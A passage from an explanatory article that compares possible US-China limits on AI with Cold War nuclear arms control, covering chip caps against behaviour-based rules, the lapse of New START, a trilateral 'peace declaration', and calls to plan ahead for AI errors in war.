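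- The two countries were roughly equal in nuclear strength when they first limited their missiles. A limit on computing power today would preserve an American advantage.

China refuses to negotiate three-way nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia because it has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each (Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). For a similar reason, it might accept an AI rule based on how a model behaves, such as a ban on releasing models that can attack computer networks on their own, more readily than a cap on chips.

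Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

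The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreement on AI may need a comparable shock. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would repeatedly cost lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out beforehand how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could do that together without giving up chips or delaying models.
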